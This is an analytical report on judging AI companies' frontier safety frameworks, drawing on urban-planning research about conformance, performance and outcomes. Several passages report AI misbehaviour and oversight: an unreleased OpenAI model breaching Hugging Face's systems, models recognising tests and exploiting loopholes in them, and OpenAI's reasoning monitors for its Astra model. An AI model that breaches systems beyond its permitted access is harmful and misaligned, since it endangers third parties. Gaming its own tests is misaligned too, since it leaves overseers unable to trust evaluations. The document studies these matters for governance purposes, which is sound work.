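# How to judge whether AI lab safety frameworks work: adherence, use and outcomes

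## What are AI safety frameworks, and why is compliance not the whole question?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable AI models and managing the risk of catastrophe from them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Meta and others came later. The companies are concerned about catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure. Nobody can judge a framework by counting events that rare, so most outside scrutiny has focused on the easier question of whether the company did what its framework requires.

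Whether a company complies with its framework matters, and now has legal consequences in California. But a company can keep every promise in its framework and still be dangerous if the promises are poor.

### What a framework contains

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. The frameworks start from threat models, which describe plausible ways an AI system could lead to catastrophic harm. Three are common: a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a model automates serious cyberattacks, and models take over AI research and speed it up.

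For each pathway the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise develop one.

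Evaluators then test models against the thresholds. They have to draw out everything a model can do, because a badly prompted model looks weaker and therefore safer than it is. If a model comes close to a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can do with the model through filters on dangerous requests, monitoring and restricted access.

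The remaining part is governance, which covers who decides, who checks and how the policy changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can demand outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company's periodic assessments of catastrophic risk from its models.

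The frameworks differ in the measures they include and the risks they cover. METR found safeguards on deployment in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities in seven. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. So even if Meta complied perfectly with its framework, an outsider would learn nothing from that about the risk from automated machine-learning research.

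### From a test result to a required action

An if-then commitment connects these parts. The company states in advance that if a model shows a given ability, the company will take a given kind of action. OpenAI went through this full cycle with a model called Astra in August and September 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while developing such a model and safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model opens a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

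A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could no longer rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI acted on that basis, although it had not shown that Astra was Critical.

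OpenAI says it took the required action immediately. It began moving work on Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused any internal activity that didn't meet the new security requirements. It also set up automated monitors to read the model's reasoning wherever Astra acted as an agent, with a security team to interrupt high-risk activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the monitoring added computing overhead of roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

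On September 1, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had enough evidence to say Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

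So OpenAI went from the "if" to the "then" in about four weeks, but doing so still took a good deal of judgement, including about how many systems count as "many". The framework also requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI itself decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient.

### How the frameworks spread, and where the law comes in

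In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to adopt protocols of this kind. Four more have joined since. In December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty as having a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

Labs revise these frameworks often. Anthropic completely rewrote its RSP in February 2026 as version 3, dropping its promise to meet its full safety standards whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI judged Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. METR's December 2025 list included version 3.0 of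 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

The Seoul commitments were voluntary. Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks in at least three places.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which must cover how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The company sets these thresholds itself, and the law makes whatever it wrote a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says this design leaves companies to devise their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says company frameworks served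 as a foundation for rules including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The European Union specifies somewhat more of what a framework must contain. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, must define measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of what models can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached.

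Legal requirements have also made it less clear what "the framework" refers to. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. Its risk tiers cover cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is a different list from the three areas in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A regulator and a journalist checking whether a company had kept to its framework could therefore be checking different promises.

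### Adherence set against risk

Suppose an outsider could know for certain whether a company followed its framework and whether its models posed high or low risk. Four combinations are possible.

| | Actual risk is low | Actual risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| **The company follows its framework** | Thresholds and safeguards fit the danger | Thresholds sit in the wrong place, or the framework leaves out the threat |
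| **The company departs from its framework** | The broken rule did little for safety, or the departure improved it | The company skipped a safeguard that mattered |

A compliance audit can tell the rows apart. It cannot tell the columns apart, and companies know this. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its adherence to the RSP about once a year, and the policy specifies that the reviewer will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". (The company has a separate process for outside review of its Risk Reports, where the reviewer does address the level of risk.)

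A lab can set its thresholds badly, as the changelog of Anthropic's policy shows. In 2023 the company treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that those abilities, at the levels it had chosen, did not warrant stronger safeguards. That mistake was on the cautious side. The threshold for automated research has caused more problems, and an error there could leave safeguards too weak.

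A model can cross that threshold either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. A doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a doubled pace would give 9 × 9 = 81 times. This left unclear whether it would count if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed down and the overall pace stayed level. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not, because there would be a good case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That argument is reasonable, but the company's perfect compliance would do little to reassure someone who finds that situation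 dangerous anyway. Anthropic itself concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A more concrete warning came in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the breach. Its framework requires full safeguards during development for models designated Critical, but Astra was the first to be designated, so the rule had not yet applied to the model that breached Hugging Face. In its August 18 statement, OpenAI did not admit to violating its framework, but it said that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Whether or not OpenAI had met every existing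 requirement, it responded to the accident by widening its rules, and so treated the old ones as too narrow.

Departures from a framework can also be harmless. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its RSP and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The extra days improved the tests by letting its teams get more out of the models, and Anthropic extended the interval to six months. This is a small case and the company was assessing itself, but it seems very unlikely that a three-day delay put anyone in danger.

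METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) provides a less clear-cut example. METR had access to non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic failed to recognize that its models had crossed the threshold, but the catastrophic risk was low at the time. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as explaining that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

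Some decisions barely affect the result of an audit. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. The RSP leaves Anthropic free to pause when no rule requires it, so an auditor would have found the company equally compliant had it released the models.

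Nobody can yet say with much confidence how well the frameworks reduce risk. More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produce the International AI Safety Report, the broadest attempt to assess the evidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary. They also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. This weakens every if-then commitment, since a company cannot respond to an ability its tests have missed.

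The safeguards in the "then" part may also fail to prevent harm. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio wrote that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". Models, safeguards and methods of attack all change quickly, and researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions before the next change. With ten attempts, skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

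### Three tests from urban planning

Urban planners have argued since the 1970s over how to tell whether a plan has worked, and three terms from their debate also apply to AI safety frameworks. Conformance is the match between what a plan says and what people then do or build, which for a framework means compliance. Performance is how much a plan informs later decisions, whether or not the people making them follow it. An outcome is a change in the world that the plan's makers wanted, such as less flood damage or a lower risk of catastrophe.

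To planners, "performance" means use in decisions. The word is easy to misread because in ordinary English, and especially in AI, it means results or test scores. If a company's managers consult their framework, argue over it and then depart from it for good reasons, the framework has performed well even though conformance is poor.

The comparison with city plans is this report's own. The planners had land and buildings in mind, and none of the works on AI frameworks discussed above makes the comparison. It fits because planners and AI companies both make written commitments about a future they cannot see clearly. It fits less well on control, because a planning department mostly steers what other people build, while an AI company writes rules for itself and usually judges whether it has kept them.

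## What do planning scholars mean when they say a plan has worked?

Research into why public plans fail grew rapidly after *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1973), a study of why a jobs programme in Oakland, California, stalled. The US Economic Development Administration had provided money for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company was to lease the terminal, expand and hire workers from minority groups. Local leaders seemed to favour the project and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

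Pressman and Wildavsky found mundane causes. Many participants had to approve the work, and agreements had to hold long after people had made them, as O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*. The two called this the complexity of joint action and supported it with a calculation. A programme has to get a clearance at each of a series of decision points. If the clearances are independent, the chance of getting all of them is the product of the separate chances. With twenty clearances, each 95% likely, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

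The calculation gives too low a probability of success because it assumes that every refusal is final. If people can ask once more after a refusal, with the same 95% chance of success, the probability of getting each clearance rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the probability that the whole programme succeeds rises to about 95%. In practice, people ask again and also combine several clearances into one deal.

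In *Vain foresight*, Kaza (2019) draws another cause of failure from the Oakland study: the programme rested on a poor theory of how its actions would lead to jobs. Even if the agency had persisted and won every approval, it could have ended up with a finished terminal and few new jobs. So a plan can fail because nobody carries it out, or because people carry it out and it doesn't have the effect its makers expected. Much of the later debate is about which kind of failure an evaluator should look for.

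### Conformance: did people do what the plan said?

In 1978 Rachelle Alterman and Morris Hill published a study of how urban land-use plans were implemented. Kaza borrows their term "planning monitor" for whoever compares a plan with what people later did or built.

Talen (1997), in *Success, failure, and conformance*, defended the conformance approach on the grounds that planning scholars had many theories about why planning fails but no definition of success, no evidence about the circumstances in which planning had succeeded, and no method for measuring success. Conformance offered a definition explicit enough to measure.

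Measuring whether results match a plan still takes some judgement about how close the match has to be. Talen had earlier compared the parks of Pueblo, Colorado, with the city's plans, and Waldner's *Planning To Perform* (2004) reports that the city had not put its parks where the plan recommended. According to Kaza, though, Talen thought it futile to insist on exact locations. She looked at the general pattern, such as whether residents had the access to parks that the plans had aimed for.

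In *Evaluating Plan Implementation*, Laurian, Day, Berke and colleagues (2004) compared plans with development permits rather than with the finished city. They checked how far officials had applied the stormwater and urban amenity policies of six New Zealand land-use plans when issuing permits, and found that implementation was generally low and varied a lot between plans. Kaza explains that the reason for using permits is that a city controls what it permits but doesn't fully control outcomes. If it adopts a plan and then issues permits that ignore it, it has broken a commitment, whatever the outcome. Similarly, an AI company can't control what a thief or a rival does, but it can control whether it runs a test it promised to run.

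Checking conformance should also matter to people who care only about results. Talen, cited by Waldner, noticed that researchers who study a plan's effects often assume that someone carried it out. If nobody did, whatever they measured probably had another cause.

An evaluator who tests only for conformance will give full marks for obedience to a bad plan. *How Plans Work*, a text on the logic of planning, gives the example of a to-do list, where a person can tick off every item and still not achieve what the list was for. Officials can also produce conformance without changing what gets built, by writing a plan around a project they have already agreed to. A Dutch planning act that took effect in July 2008 was supposed to make development follow plans. Researchers for the Dutch government institute PBL found, in *Plan-led planning systems in development-led practices*, that municipalities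 did adopt more land-use plans afterwards, but used them mainly to follow and facilitate development.

Janin Rivolin (2007), in *Conforming and performing planning*, goes further and argues that European countries should give up planning systems built on conformance. In these systems, an approved plan gives landowners development rights, which raise the value of their land and are very hard to take back. Officials check whether each project formally matches the plan but have little power to improve the project. He is criticising the legal system rather than the test evaluators use, but the two are connected because people who expect a check on paperwork will put their effort into the paperwork.

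### Performance: did the plan inform later decisions?

Andreas Faludi came to a different view of plans through a study in the 1970s, in which he and his colleagues compared planning in Leiden, in the Netherlands, with planning in Oxford. They started with fairly routine building projects and then asked what part the plans had played. In *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (1996), Faludi recalls that more than two thirds of Leiden's building permits contravened the relevant plans, which were legally binding. Judged by conformance, the plans had failed badly, even though the Netherlands was known worldwide for its planning.

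The team came to think many of the departures were sensible. One plan provided for high-rise housing, but by the time of construction some years later, buyers preferred low-rise homes and developers refused to build anything else. Faludi saw no benefit in insisting on towers. In another case, the man behind a neighbourhood of about 5,000 homes pushed it through almost regardless of the plan, working from a chart on his office wall that showed which developer had which part of the site. He still wanted the city to adopt a legal plan eventually, because one of his neighbours had started building a shed.

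Faludi admits that the order of the research skewed its findings. Because the team studied the projects first, they saw the plans as the builders did, as obstacles to urgent work. A team that started with residents who had bought homes relying on the plan might have been less forgiving.

From this, and from British work in operational research, he concluded that planning exists to improve day-to-day decisions, and that a plan is effective if people refer to it when they decide, even if they then do something else. Departing from a plan would prove failure only if the plan contained superior wisdom, and in Leiden it often didn't. He thinks this applies best to what he calls strategic plans, which record the agreements reached so far among people who will each go on making their own decisions. A project plan, by contrast, is a blueprint that specifies the results in advance, so conformance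 is a fair test of it.

Alexander and Faludi (1989), in *Planning and plan implementation*, tried to turn this into a rigorous method. They describe one view of planning as control of the future, under which a plan that nobody implements has failed. The opposing view treats planning as decision-making under uncertainty. Implementation is then no longer a criterion, but it becomes hard to say strictly what makes a plan good. In a middle position they also describe, implementation still matters, but departures from the plan are acceptable as long as the outcomes are beneficial. The table lists their method's five criteria in plain terms and applies them to the towers that were never built in Leiden.

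| Criterion | What the evaluator has to find out | The Leiden towers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Did decisions and results match the plan? | No |
| Rational process | Did the plan's makers reason soundly? | Depends on how they estimated demand |
| Optimality ex ante | Was it the best choice on what they knew then? | Possibly, if buyers seemed to want flats |
| Optimality ex post | Was it the best choice on what people know now? | No, buyers wanted low-rise homes |
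| Utilisation | Did later decision-makers use the plan? | Only if officials consulted it before they approved low-rise |

The two optimality criteria protect planners from being judged by hindsight. A reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, and an evaluator who looks only at outcomes will mistake bad luck for bad planning. The criteria also keep evaluators from crediting a careless plan that happened to suit later conditions.

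In *Evaluation of Strategic Plans*, Mastop and Faludi (1997) develop the idea of utilisation into the performance principle. They compare a strategic plan to a signpost for people who will make decisions later, and argue that it is a mistake to judge such a plan by whether the final outcome conforms to it.

As Waldner describes it, their procedure nevertheless begins with conformance. The evaluator first looks for departures from the plan. For each one, the evaluator considers whether the plan bears on the decision at hand, whether it broadly agrees with the decision-makers' other current policies, and what the arguments are for and against complying. The aim is to form a considered opinion on whether the plan's makers managed "to inject some relevant considerations into subsequent deliberations". Starting with departures saves effort, but an evaluator who looks no further when a decision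 matches the plan may credit the plan with influence it never had, since the decision-makers may not have read it.

A plan that people did not follow can still count as having performed, but only if three conditions hold. The plan has to bear on the decision. The people deciding have to know what is in it and weigh it while they could still choose either way. And their reasons for departing from it have to stand up against the reasons for complying. Suppose a plan sets aside a field for housing and a later survey shows that the field floods. The council goes back to the plan, sees that the housing was there to be near a school, and picks a dry site near the same school. The plan performed in this case, but it would not have if the council had happened to pick the same site without opening the plan.

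Making that distinction requires knowing what happened inside the two councils. *Performance of national policies*, a Dutch paper on plans of this kind, calls later decision-making a "black box" that evaluators have to open, because comparing conditions before and after the plan won't show the plan's influence. Evaluators often can't open it. Faludi's team learned about the wall chart only because its owner pointed to it.

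The performance test is also easy to abuse. A competent official can nearly always come up with an argument for departing from a plan, even after doing so. If officials can pass the test by saying they considered the plan and had good reasons to depart from it, hardly any plan will fail. Even honest use of a plan doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a persuasive plan with a mistaken forecast will mislead everyone who takes it seriously.

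Still, the performance test picks up something that conformance misses. *Stagnation in housing production* (Korthals Altes, 2006) applied both tests to Dutch policies for containing urban growth. Development conformed well to the policies, but the policies did badly at helping officials make decisions about a slump in housebuilding. In New Zealand, *What Makes Plan Implementation Successful?* (Berke, Backhurst and colleagues, 2006) found that plans and planners had an important influence on implementation when it was measured as conformance, and less influence when it was measured as performance. A report that "the plan was influential" is therefore incomplete unless it says which measure the evaluator used. Some researchers now use the two tests together, as *Assessing Land Use Plan Implementation* does for a regional plan in Israel.

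### Outcomes: did anything get better?

Neither test shows whether a plan did any good. Waldner separates evaluation with a "little e" from evaluation with a "Big E". A little-e evaluator of a zoning ordinance checks whether the city followed it when issuing permits, while a Big-E evaluator looks at the kind of community that resulted.

*Impact-based Planning Evaluation* (Shahab, Clinch and O'Neill, 2019) makes the fullest case for judging plans by their effects. Evaluators who check results against a plan's objectives will miss its side effects, and the objectives may have rested on wrong assumptions or gone out of date. Evaluators of performance mainly ask whether the plan helped people decide, so they can miss its effects altogether. Shahab and colleagues want evaluators to count every effect, intended or not. They keep conformance and performance as criteria and add four more: efficiency,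 equity, acceptability to the public and politicians, and the institutional arrangements a policy operates through.

The three approaches can lead to different judgments of the same plan, such as a ban on building in a floodplain. To test conformance, an evaluator counts the permits that officials issued inside the flood zone. To test performance, the evaluator checks whether officials consulted the flood map when they decided where to allow building. To test outcomes, the evaluator measures flood damage. Shahab and colleagues' approach also considers whether the ban pushed up rents elsewhere in town and who paid the higher rents. Officials could enforce the ban perfectly and still see damage rise if new building upstream sends more water down the river.

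Planning scholars don't use these terms consistently. Shahab and colleagues describe conformance as a match between a policy's outcomes and its objectives. *A conformance based framework*, a study of 27 Brazilian state capitals between 1990 and 2020, compares intended and observed changes in areas such as housing and urban sprawl. Under the definitions used here, such comparisons are outcome evaluations, because they measure the state of the city and not whether anyone took the actions in the plan.

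Most people would choose the outcome test if they could. But Laurian and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the outcomes of plans*, found that planners rarely monitor the results of land-use and environmental plans. They blame a lack of methods and the difficulty of showing that planning caused a change. Flood damage may fall because of the ban, or because of three dry winters. To tell which, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the plan, which nobody can observe directly.

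Waldner advises matching the test to the job the plan was supposed to do. Goal attainment suits a blueprint, use in later decisions suits a guide, and impact suits a plan meant to remedy a problem. This is sensible, but many plans have more than one job, and a single test would miss part of what they are for. A safety framework, for example, contains blueprint-like promises, such as an outside review about once a year. It is also supposed to guide decisions about models that nobody has built yet, and its overall purpose is to remedy a danger.

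### Kaza's objection: which plan, and whose decision?

Kaza thinks the conformance and performance camps both wrongly assume a single plan, fixed on the day of its adoption, followed by a decision process that someone can watch. He finds little of this in real cities. Planners, businesses and others in Providence, Rhode Island, produced twenty plans for its downtown from the late 1950s on. By the mid-2000s builders had carried out only a few of the proposals, but later plans had reused ideas from earlier ones and some of those ideas were gradually built, so it isn't clear which plan should get the credit. McHenry County had 43 plans in operation at once, some with deliberately conflicting positions on new roads. After Hurricane Katrina, the New Orleans city council and the state's recovery authority both adopted three plans that contradicted each other.

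He uses an example of two navigators from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman to show how much depends on the type of plan. A European navigator sets a course before leaving port and spends the voyage correcting deviations from it. A Trukese navigator, from the Pacific islands now called Chuuk, sets only a goal and uses skill and experience to respond to wind and current along the way. Both have plans, but only the European's is fixed on a chart that an observer can compare with her track. The Trukese navigator's plan is unwritten and changes as she sails.

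The European may reach port by a different route from the one she planned. She may abandon the course in a storm but still steer for the same port, and the plan is then still of some use. Or she may change her destination halfway, which makes most of the plan useless. Kaza at one point labels arrival "conformance" and keeping to the course "performance", which doesn't fit the way Faludi uses the words. It is clearer to call arrival the outcome and keeping to the course conformance, and to say that the plan performs if she uses it to decide what to do about the storm.

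Kaza then describes several types of plan for which "was it implemented?" is a poor question. One is the design, a set of tightly linked decisions, such as a budget or a site plan, where changing one forces changes in others. If builders hit bad drainage, they use the site plan to work out what else has to move. The finished building won't match the site plan, even though the plan shaped it. Kaza grants that the performance test works well for designs.

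A contingency plan is for events that may never happen. A disaster recovery plan may be valuable mostly because it makes an organisation think about a future it would rather ignore. Some contingency plans also depend on other people. For example, a town might plan to require denser housing once a separate water district upgrades the sewer. If the district doesn't upgrade it, the town hasn't failed to implement its plan. A strategy combines many contingency plans for different futures. Only one future happens, so most of these plans go unused, and counting them as failures would penalise the planner for being prepared.

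Much of this is right, but it doesn't invalidate the tests. Kaza's complaint about multiple plans applies most strongly to cities, where dozens of bodies plan without consulting each other. An AI company publishes dated versions of its framework and makes most of the relevant decisions itself, so it is closer to the European navigator. It may also have an internal plan, the equivalent of a chart on the office wall, in which case an outsider who studies the published framework is studying the wrong plan. Hidden decisions make evidence scarce, but they don't make the question meaningless. Kaza himself recommends "deep ethnographic methods" for finding out how people use plans, which only makes sense if it is possible to find out.

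Kaza's own alternative is to ask who finds a plan useful and how. This has a bigger problem, because it is very hard for a plan to fail that test. In California, the Campo Band of Mission Indians agreed to allow a landfill on its reservation. Neighbours organised in response and used the courts and political pressure to stop it. Kaza counts this among the ways people use plans, but if a plan can be useful by helping its opponents defeat it, it's difficult to imagine a useless one. He also counts as useful a planning exercise in Atlanta that took up an estimated $4.4 million worth of participants' time and did little to change the status quo. He does so because a later study found that the coalitions formed there had helped to create a regional transport authority. That may well be true, but it is a causal claim about the effects of a plan, the kind of claim he says is so difficult to establish.

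He is more persuasive on why organisations write plans. A study he cites of hundreds of new firms found that having a business plan made no discernible difference to whether they survived or made money. Firms wrote them because governments or investors insisted, or because similar firms had them. Safety frameworks may have spread for similar reasons, since some companies published theirs after a summit pledge and the law now requires some to publish one, so their spread isn't necessarily a sign of progress. Managers may still come to rely on a document that they wrote only under pressure, but an evaluator shouldn't count the existence of a plan as evidence that anyone uses it.

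### Durham's housing policy, and commitments that nobody has tested

The last of Kaza's types is the policy, a rule for making consistent decisions in situations that recur. His example is a policy that Durham, North Carolina, adopted in 2012 on where subsidised housing should go. It requires officials to check that each proposed project won't add to a concentration of poverty or subsidised housing in its block group, a small census area, and it specifies how to measure concentration. Kaza reports that by 2018 no proposal for low-income or special-needs housing had reached the stage of choosing a site, which is when the policy applies.

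An evaluator of conformance would find no violations in six years, but there were also no cases to which the policy applied, so the compliance rate is undefined. The lack of violations doesn't show what officials would do with a project in the wrong place that had money and political support. An evaluator of performance would also have nothing to assess, because officials had made no decisions in which they could have used the policy.

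Kaza suggests looking beyond the officials. Housing developers might have read the policy and passed over sites that were unlikely to win approval. The county might have considered it when awarding grants or tax credits, and campaigners might have used it to press for more affordable housing. These are all plausible, but Kaza doesn't report that any of them happened.

The policy may have steered developers away from poor neighbourhoods, as the city wanted. It may instead have put them off building subsidised housing anywhere in Durham, which would have harmed the people it was supposed to help. Or there may have been no money for such projects, in which case the policy had no effect. The city's files would look the same in each case. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask developers which sites they had considered and why they dropped them, and compare Durham with similar cities that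 had no such policy. Until then, an evaluator should record the commitment as "untested", a separate category from "kept" and "broken".

Officials could test whether the rule is clear enough to use before a real proposal arrives. Two officials could separately apply it to past or invented projects and see whether they reach the same answer. This wouldn't show whether the city would stick to the rule when doing so was expensive.

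If-then commitments in AI safety frameworks are policies of this kind, and many are untested. Until Astra, OpenAI's requirements for models at the Critical level were untested in the same way as Durham's housing policy. The AI case is harder to judge because an AI company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas anyone in Durham can find out whether a developer has proposed a site. If a company has no record of a model crossing the threshold, that may mean that no model was dangerous enough to trigger the rule, or that one was and the company's tests missed it.

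## What have studies of city plans found?

Researchers can't give a reliable figure for how often cities follow their plans, because most studies cover a single city or district and they measure different things, from the use of each plot of land to the number of parking spaces in new buildings. Very few have tested whether a plan caused what happened after it. In *Planning as Bargaining*, Millard-Ball (2021) writes that there is "surprisingly little evidence" that plans have any impact. His own two studies of the question, one on climate plans and one on plans for building near railway stations, reached different results.

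### How closely do people follow plans?

The oldest method is to compare the plan with what people later built. Alterman and Hill did this in Israel in 1978, and later comparisons have often found large gaps, including in Leiden, Pueblo and New Zealand. According to Kaza, the New Zealand plans favoured low-impact development, which means building so that rain soaks into the ground near where it falls, but Berke and colleagues did not find those principles in the permit applications. Developers write the applications, so the gap arose before officials made any decisions.

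Brody and Highfield (2005) compared wetland development in Florida with the plans local governments had adopted. Millard-Ball (2012), in *Do City Climate Plans Reduce Emissions?*, considers such work a considerable advance in measuring results, but points out that it doesn't show whether the plans contributed to those results. For example, if a county's plan protects a swamp that nobody could afford to drain, development will match the plan even though the swamp would have stayed undeveloped without it.

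Two studies of the same district plan in central Israel used different methods and reached different conclusions. *The actual impact of comprehensive land-use plans* used remote sensing and digital maps to compare the land uses in the original plan with actual development, and found fundamental gaps. *Assessing Land Use Plan Implementation* also looked at the context of the decisions, and concluded that people had followed and used the plan more than one would think from the numbers alone. These conclusions could both be right, because Israeli planners had moved towards deciding case by case and revising plans as they went. A researcher who starts from the original map will therefore count some properly approved changes as departures from the plan.

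The result also depends on when a plan is evaluated. Kaza notes that anyone who evaluated one of Providence's 1960s downtown plans in the following decade would have called it a failure, although builders gradually took up some of the early ideas.

Researchers know a bit more about when people follow a plan, which is usually when it suits them. Millard-Ball reviews several examples in his 2021 paper. The Sacramento region had a voluntary plan, called the Blueprint, to steer growth towards public transport. Local governments followed it only as far as it matched what they already wanted, and one tried to get it changed to fit its own growth. Youngstown, Ohio, adopted policies of "smart shrinkage", most of which made little progress because landowners and others saw little benefit in them. In Florida, local plans reinforced existing patterns of development and did little to limit building in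 areas exposed to hurricanes. These examples are worrying because a plan matters most when following it means doing something people would rather not do.

Legal force is not a sure remedy, since Leiden's plans were legally binding. Millard-Ball explains the difficulty with two imaginary cities that are identical except for their plans. Farmville's plan keeps the land for agriculture, while Towerville's calls for high-rise buildings. A developer proposes a ten-storey apartment block in each. If both councils have discretion over individual projects, either can approve or refuse the block, and a skilful lawyer will find a pretext for either decision. The result then depends on who sits on the council, and the plan may just be another sign of what those people wanted.

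### Did climate plans change what cities did?

Millard-Ball used climate plans to test this on a large scale. By the end of 2011, more than 600 American local governments had joined the Cities for Climate Protection campaign. Members promised to inventory their greenhouse gas emissions, set a target for cutting them, and write and carry out a plan. Climate plans are still common. J-PAL's *Reviewing the Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Local Climate Action* (2026) reports that more than half of the fifty largest American cities have one.

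His 2012 study covers 478 Californian cities. Cities rarely updated their emissions inventories, and only those doing climate planning had any, so he used eight substitutes for emissions, such as the number of home solar installations and the share of commuters who drive alone. More than 80% of the climate plans adopted in California addressed each of these except street lighting, which two thirds addressed. If the plans were working, at least one of the eight measures should have improved.

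In a simple comparison, cities with plans did better than cities outside the campaign on all eight measures. But environmentally minded voters may push a city both to write a plan and to build cycle paths, in which case the city would have built the paths without the plan. Millard-Ball used four statistical models to separate the effect of the plans from the effect of such differences between cities. The first adjusts for differences such as population, education and how residents vote on environmental questions. The second also matches each city that began climate planning with five that were about as likely to begin that year but didn't. The third compares each city with its own earlier record, which removes the influence of anything about the city that stays the same, such as roofs that suit solar panels. The fourth combines the second and third. He could run all four models for only five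 of the measures.

| Measure | Sign of an effect from having a plan | What happened on further checking |
|---|---|---|
| Certified green buildings | None. Cities with plans had slightly fewer | No change |
| Compulsory green building rules | In a typical city, the chance of adopting them in 2009 rose from 1% to 6% | The plan's effect was no longer significant with a longer delay, though earlier steps in the process still showed one |
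| Home solar installations | About 13 more, where the median city had 20 | Disappeared when he compared cities with their own past |
| Spending on street lighting | None | No change |
| Waste reduction programmes | Slightly more, on the edge of statistical significance | Disappeared after small changes to the model |
| Spending on walking and cycling | None | No change |
| Petrol sales | Lower | Depended on two cities, Berkeley and San Francisco |
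| Commuters driving alone | Fewer | Disappeared when he looked at changes within cities |

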